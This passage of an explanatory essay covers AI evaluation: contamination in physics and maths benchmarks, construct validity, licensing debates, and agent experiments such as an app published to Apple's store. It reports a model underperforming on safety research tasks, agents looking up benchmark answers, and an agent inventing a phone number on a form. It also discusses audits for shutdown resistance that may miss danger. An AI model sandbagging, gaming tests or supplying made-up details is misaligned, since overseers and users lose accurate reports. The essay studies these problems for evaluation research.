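| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Several of GPT-6 Astra's answers looked wrong at first, but the experts then found errors in their own solutions. Chandra and colleagues cannot completely rule out a leak, because some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems. Even if the 50 problems were a random sample, a single score of 49 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 89% to over 99%. GLM's unexpected improvement without the web came largely from a group of linked problems, where an early sign error in the web run made later answers wrong.

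Removing web access had little effect, which suggests that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. They still had to apply what they had memorised. One problem takes a published calculation for five-dimensional spacetime and asks for the four-dimensional result. Gemini and GLM had the paper available but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged. GPT-6 Astra got the right answer, which required adapting the equations and solving them numerically.

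Mathematicians have run a similar test with proofs. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten problems that their contributors had solved but not published. About 30 expert referees judged the proofs without knowing which system had written them. Seven problems received at least one acceptable proof, though *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions that this counts the four systems together and is not a 70% score for any one of them. One proof impressed the referees with a new approach. On another problem, three systems succeeded by translating the contributor's earlier published proof, and several solutions borrowed its wording without citing it. Referees also complained that the systems often spelled out routine steps but gave too little detail on the hard ones. The tests took place in late May and early June, before the release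 of GPT-6 Astra.

The cleanest evidence against memorisation comes from AI solving a long-open problem, because the training data could not have contained the solution. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. The release included a formal version that a computer can check. As Chandra and colleagues note, the proof solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous list of unsolved questions in mathematics.

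In 2023, AI Snake Oil suggested that a model might pass exams with much shallower reasoning than a person needs. This no longer works as a general explanation of high scores in mathematics and theoretical physics, but it is still a reasonable suspicion about a particular model on a particular test, as the five-dimensional formulas show. We also can't infer a model's success rate from a single proof.

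Even new questions may end up in later models' training data, and Chandra and colleagues have already put theirs online. First Proof's organisers write new problems for each batch, but their third, in October 2026, also introduced negative marks for wrong proofs. *From Solvers to Research* therefore advises against pooling the third batch's results with the second's. Constantly replacing questions gives up some of the comparability that, for Hardt, makes benchmarks useful. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, his group has also proved that progress can stall after a few rounds when researchers keep adding questions designed to defeat the latest models.

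New questions also don't stop developers from training models on similar problems. A developer could commission thousands of original problems that, like those in TheoPhysEval, adapt a published calculation and ask for a number. A model trained on them would probably do better on any new set in that style, perhaps without improving at other physics.

### Whether a test measures what its name says

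Chandra and colleagues do not present their 98% as a measure of skill at physics research, which also involves constructing theories, choosing a question and turning it into a calculation. In their experience, which they admit they cannot quantify, current agents have poor taste in problems and are bad at switching to a simpler one when stuck.

Many benchmark makers are less careful. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening with a language model cut them to 522. A team of 29 experts then kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

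| Practice | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks have a widely agreed definition. That figure is uncertain because when two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to these conferences, and a test may be valid even if its paper offers no evidence of validity. Even so, the results support Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that people draw conclusions from scores without establishing what the scores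 measure.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

- define the quality the benchmark measures, including what the definition leaves out;
- keep other skills, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score;
- choose questions that represent the whole task, and vary their wording;
- explain the limits of any reused questions;
- check for contamination and hold some questions back;
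- report uncertainty and compare models statistically;
- study the errors;
- argue explicitly that the test is valid for its purpose.

They apply these to GSM8K and find it generally valid for school maths, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. They are more doubtful when people use it as evidence of "logical reasoning". Construct validity therefore looks attainable for narrow claims, but harder to attain for something like a chatbot's political opinions, where a written definition would expose the disagreement without settling it. Kapoor remains dissatisfied, and the abstract of his thesis talk, in Princeton University's *Sayash Kapoor will present his FPO "The Missing Science of AI Evaluation"* (2026), describes a crisis in which performance in the lab fails to predict usefulness in the real world.

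### A worked example

A company might advertise a chatbot for tenants as "correct on 90% of housing-law questions, ahead of our rival's 86%," based on 200 multiple-choice questions from a public quiz, each asked once.

The lead is weak even on the company's own terms. Suppose only its chatbot got 20 of the questions right, only the rival got another 12 right, and the two tied on the rest. If they were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five.

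To make the claim credible, the company should first state what it means by "correct". It might call a reply correct if a tenant who follows it will know their rights and the deadline for using them, in disputes over eviction, deposits and repairs. Multiple choice is then the wrong format, because tenants don't supply a list of possible answers. The company asks housing lawyers to write 400 new questions based on a random sample of recent calls to an advice line. It keeps the questions offline and uses them to test a version of the chatbot whose training has already finished.

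Tenants also phrase the same question differently, so the lawyers write each one in five ways, from a formal query to a hurried message with spelling mistakes. Other lawyers grade the replies without knowing which chatbot produced them. The five versions pose the same legal problem, so the company calculates its margin of error from the 400 questions, not the 2,000 replies. It also reads the wrong answers. If most of them give an out-of-date deadline, tenants facing eviction run a serious risk that the average score doesn't show.

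The new advertisement might read: "Lawyers judged 78% of replies correct, give or take four points, on 400 new questions about eviction, deposits and repairs. Results ranged from 74% to 81% depending on the wording. We found no clear difference from our rival."

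## What flawed evaluation implies for claims about capability and risk

Anthropic published *Challenges in evaluating AI systems*, its own account of how tests mislead, on 4 October 2023, the date on the slides of Narayanan and Kapoor's talk. It says that models may have been trained on questions from the MMLU benchmark, and that relabelling the options from (A) to (1) can change a model's accuracy by about 5%.

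Narayanan and Kapoor use flaws in evaluation to argue against people who take a high score as a sign that AI will soon transform or endanger society. Many people who work on AI safety point to the same flaws but worry that tests will miss dangers. The two groups disagree mainly about whether flawed tests make a model look more or less capable than it is.

### Scores and social impact

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view most fully in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its largest economic and social effects to take decades. They distinguish inventing new methods, such as LLMs, from developing products and from people and firms adopting those products. Benchmarks measure progress in methods, which they think people keep mistaking for progress in applications.

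Suppose a model drafts sound contracts in a test. A software company still has to build a product that can find a client's earlier contracts, and a law firm has to decide who checks the drafts and who is liable for mistakes. The test covers none of this. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the tasks that are easiest to score tend to be the least like professional work, so the AI community regularly overestimates the effect of its progress.

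Most of this argument would hold even if benchmarks were perfect, because it rests on how slowly organisations change. It also gives little reassurance about misuse, since criminals don't need organisations to change. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that misuse needs a separate argument. They argue that governments should invest in resilience, meaning defences spread across society, because keeping powerful models out of the wrong hands relies on a single chokepoint. In an earlier essay, listed in their *At a glance*, they compared making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. If they are right, testing a model on its own can't establish how dangerous it is, because the danger also depends on society's defences.

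### The dispute over licensing

The talk opposed licences for AI developers, but Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument against them does not depend on flawed tests. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), they argue that malicious developers would ignore the rule. Regulators could monitor data centres for large training runs, but training keeps getting cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. They estimate that Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, cost under $1 million to train, though this assumes a rental price near the bottom of the range they cite, and the top of the range gives about $2.3 million. In their view, licensing would gain a few years at most.

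A few companies would control the best models. A security flaw in one model could affect thousands of apps, and an applicant rejected by one hiring model might be rejected everywhere. The companies would also gain influence over public debate and their own regulators.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied that a rule can hardly be both unenforceable and a serious restraint on competition. Mowshowitz acknowledged that a rule could harm other developers without stopping enough of them. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor describe, since honest firms would obey the rule and malicious ones would not. Mowshowitz's stronger objection is that pointing to the risks of concentration does not address the reasoning behind fears of extinction. Someone who thinks an advanced model might kill everyone would accept a less competitive market and value a delay of a few years.

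### Tests that miss a danger

Anthropic gives an example of a test that gave its models misleadingly good scores. It measured social bias with a benchmark on which 0 means no bias, and some models scored 0. A colleague who had helped build the benchmark then asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and it turned out that they weren't.

In another case, the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, tested an Anthropic model for dangerous abilities such as acquiring resources or resisting shutdown. Auditors usually withhold details of their methods to protect the test. After reading the final report, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their methods. A company has an interest in saying that auditors need its help, but Anthropic was also admitting that the audit may have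 been too lenient.

Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, points out in *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) that a better prompting technique can overturn a negative result. Google's Gemini Ultra set a record on MMLU with one new technique, and days later Microsoft narrowly beat it by using another on GPT-4. Anyone who had measured GPT-4's limit a week earlier would have underestimated it.

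Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and behaviour supports Apollo here. A genuine success shows that a model has a capability, but a failure shows only how it behaves under one prompt. A model might also hold back. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If a model did the same in a test of dangerous abilities, asking more questions of the same kind would not correct the score.

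By this reasoning alone, no one could ever call a model safe, because someone might always find a better prompt. Apollo suggests measuring how much effort it takes to bring out a behaviour. It also hopes for statistical guarantees, such as a chance below 1 in 10,000 of a bad outcome in normal use. To support that figure with 95% confidence, a tester would need to run about 30,000 independent trials typical of normal use and see no bad outcomes.

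### Errors in both directions

Narayanan and Kapoor's later research on agents finds that evaluations can both overstate and understate capability. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web use, science and customer service, for a total of 21,730 runs at about $40,000. They used a language model to help search the logs from four of the benchmarks. Some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers online instead of solving the tasks, which inflated their scores. The instructions for another benchmark were not to guess, and models such as Claude Opus 4.1 withheld correct answers because they were unsure whether they had found enough information. The logs also showed agents booking flights with the wrong credit card, which would be a costly mistake in a real product.

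In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a project with Stephan Rabanser, Narayanan and Kapoor took four dimensions of reliability from safety-critical engineering:

- consistency, or whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions;
- robustness, or how well it copes when conditions change;
- predictability, or whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail;
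- safety, or how severe the consequences are when it does fail.

They found that agents' accuracy had improved drastically, but their reliability had improved much more slowly. An average score can understate or overstate an agent's usefulness, depending on whether the user needs it to succeed once or every time. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, and the chance of ten successes is p¹⁰.

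| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 35% |

An attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once, while an airline that lets an agent book tickets needs it to succeed nearly every time. A score of 50% could therefore lead people to underestimate the risk from the attacker and overestimate the booking agent's reliability. Real attempts are rarely independent, so the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once and the agent's chance of succeeding nearly every time are both closer to the average score than they would be if attempts were independent.

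Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) say in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks can both overstate and understate ability. A task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train on, and a controlled test leaves out many of the complications of real work, so scores can be too high. Scores can be too low because an agent may fail when it meets a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and because benchmarks have small budgets. The leaderboard runs cost less than $2 each on average, whereas Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini spent about $20,000 having Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that turns code into a form computers can run.

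Kapoor and colleagues propose adding open-world evaluations, which test an agent on one or a few long tasks, usually in real settings. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and they judge it largely by reading its logs. Three of the paper's 18 authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, so the two camps overlap more than their conclusions suggest.

### An agent publishes an app

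For their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the code than in whether the agent could sign the app, publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and deal with the reviewers. The agent ran Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a program that gives a model tools and lets it work for long periods. The researchers gave it a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. Setting this up took about eight hours of human work and $50, and they did two dry runs without submitting the app.

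The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The total cost was about $1,000, with $25 spent on building and submitting the app and the rest on checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent, unprompted, handed the checks to other agents and shortened its memory files, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

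People stepped in five times. Apple's rules or a software crash caused four of these interventions. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it could not find login details that the researchers had already supplied. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's form, and nobody noticed until later. The researchers had told it that they would count avoidable requests for help, and they suspect this may have encouraged it to invent the number. The app itself has a sound switch that does nothing.

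A benchmark that checked only whether the app appeared in the store would have missed the phone number, and one that allowed no help might have recorded a failure. The experiment shows that an agent can do nearly all of this task, but not how often it would succeed. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. Apple's reviewers also raised no substantive objections, so the agent never had to answer any. Kapoor and colleagues still thought the result important enough to warn Apple, four weeks before publication, that spammers might soon submit thousands of apps. A modest success rate could be enough for spammers to do that.

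### From code to finished products

Programming offers some direct evidence of the gap between benchmark scores and usefulness. In the SWE-bench benchmark, models try to fix real software faults, and automatic tests check their solutions. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues write in the essay version of *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that the software's maintainers would not accept most of the solutions that pass.

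Larger projects show a similar gap. Carlini's compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and passed a large fraction of the standard tests. But users complained that, as delivered, it failed on "hello world", the usual first exercise for beginners. Wilson Lin of the software company Cursor had hundreds of agents spend a week building a web browser. They wrote over a million lines of code. The browser could display simple websites but was far from ready for ordinary use.

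People disagreed sharply about both projects, and Kapoor and colleagues think this was partly because neither came with a clear statement of what it measured. The results were impressive evidence that agents can work productively for long periods on a well-defined task, but less impressive evidence that they can produce software people would want to use. Two projects are too few to show how large the gap between these two abilities usually is.

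### What outsiders can check now

After OpenAI withdrew Codex from general use in 2023, outside researchers needed the company's permission to query it. Some outsiders now have much more access. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, used Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

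Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up. Readers can check how METR reasons from the remaining evidence but have to trust its judgement about the rest. METR does at least make its own judgements, and in a separate review it said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But a second team could not repeat the assessment without Anthropic's consent, so Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about closed models still applies. The transparency reports they proposed in 2023 would not have covered this evidence, because those reports concerned how people use chatbots.

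METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, while Narayanan and Kapoor's project has tested open-ended ones. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both. They were expert judges, but they may have graded too harshly because they had their own answers in mind.

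In a separate test for *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to find a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human researchers' improvement. Two papers and one technique are a small sample, but the results are compatible with METR's. AI could speed up research a good deal by doing the well-specified parts while people choose the questions and decide which ideas to pursue.

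### Narayanan and Kapoor's position in late 2026

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor rejected "fast takeoff" scenarios, in which AI improves so quickly that society has no time to adapt, so they saw no point in imagining the world beyond the advanced AI they described. By July 2026 they were more guarded. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference that their framework was correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurred, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

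On 10 November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor announced a new research organisation, STABL, with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and say they take recursive self-improvement seriously. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. One of their examples of the second attitude is resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers.

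This is a change of emphasis more than a reversal, since the 2025 essay already allowed that AI could be as transformative as electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect people and organisations to set the pace of social change. They also keep resilience at the centre of policy, with alignment (getting AI systems to behave as intended) as only one defence among many. The clearest change is in what they want from evaluation. In 2023 they mostly used it to check whether claims about AI went too far, but now they also want early warning of what AI might soon be able to do. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones, and plan to repeat the research test regularly with newer models.
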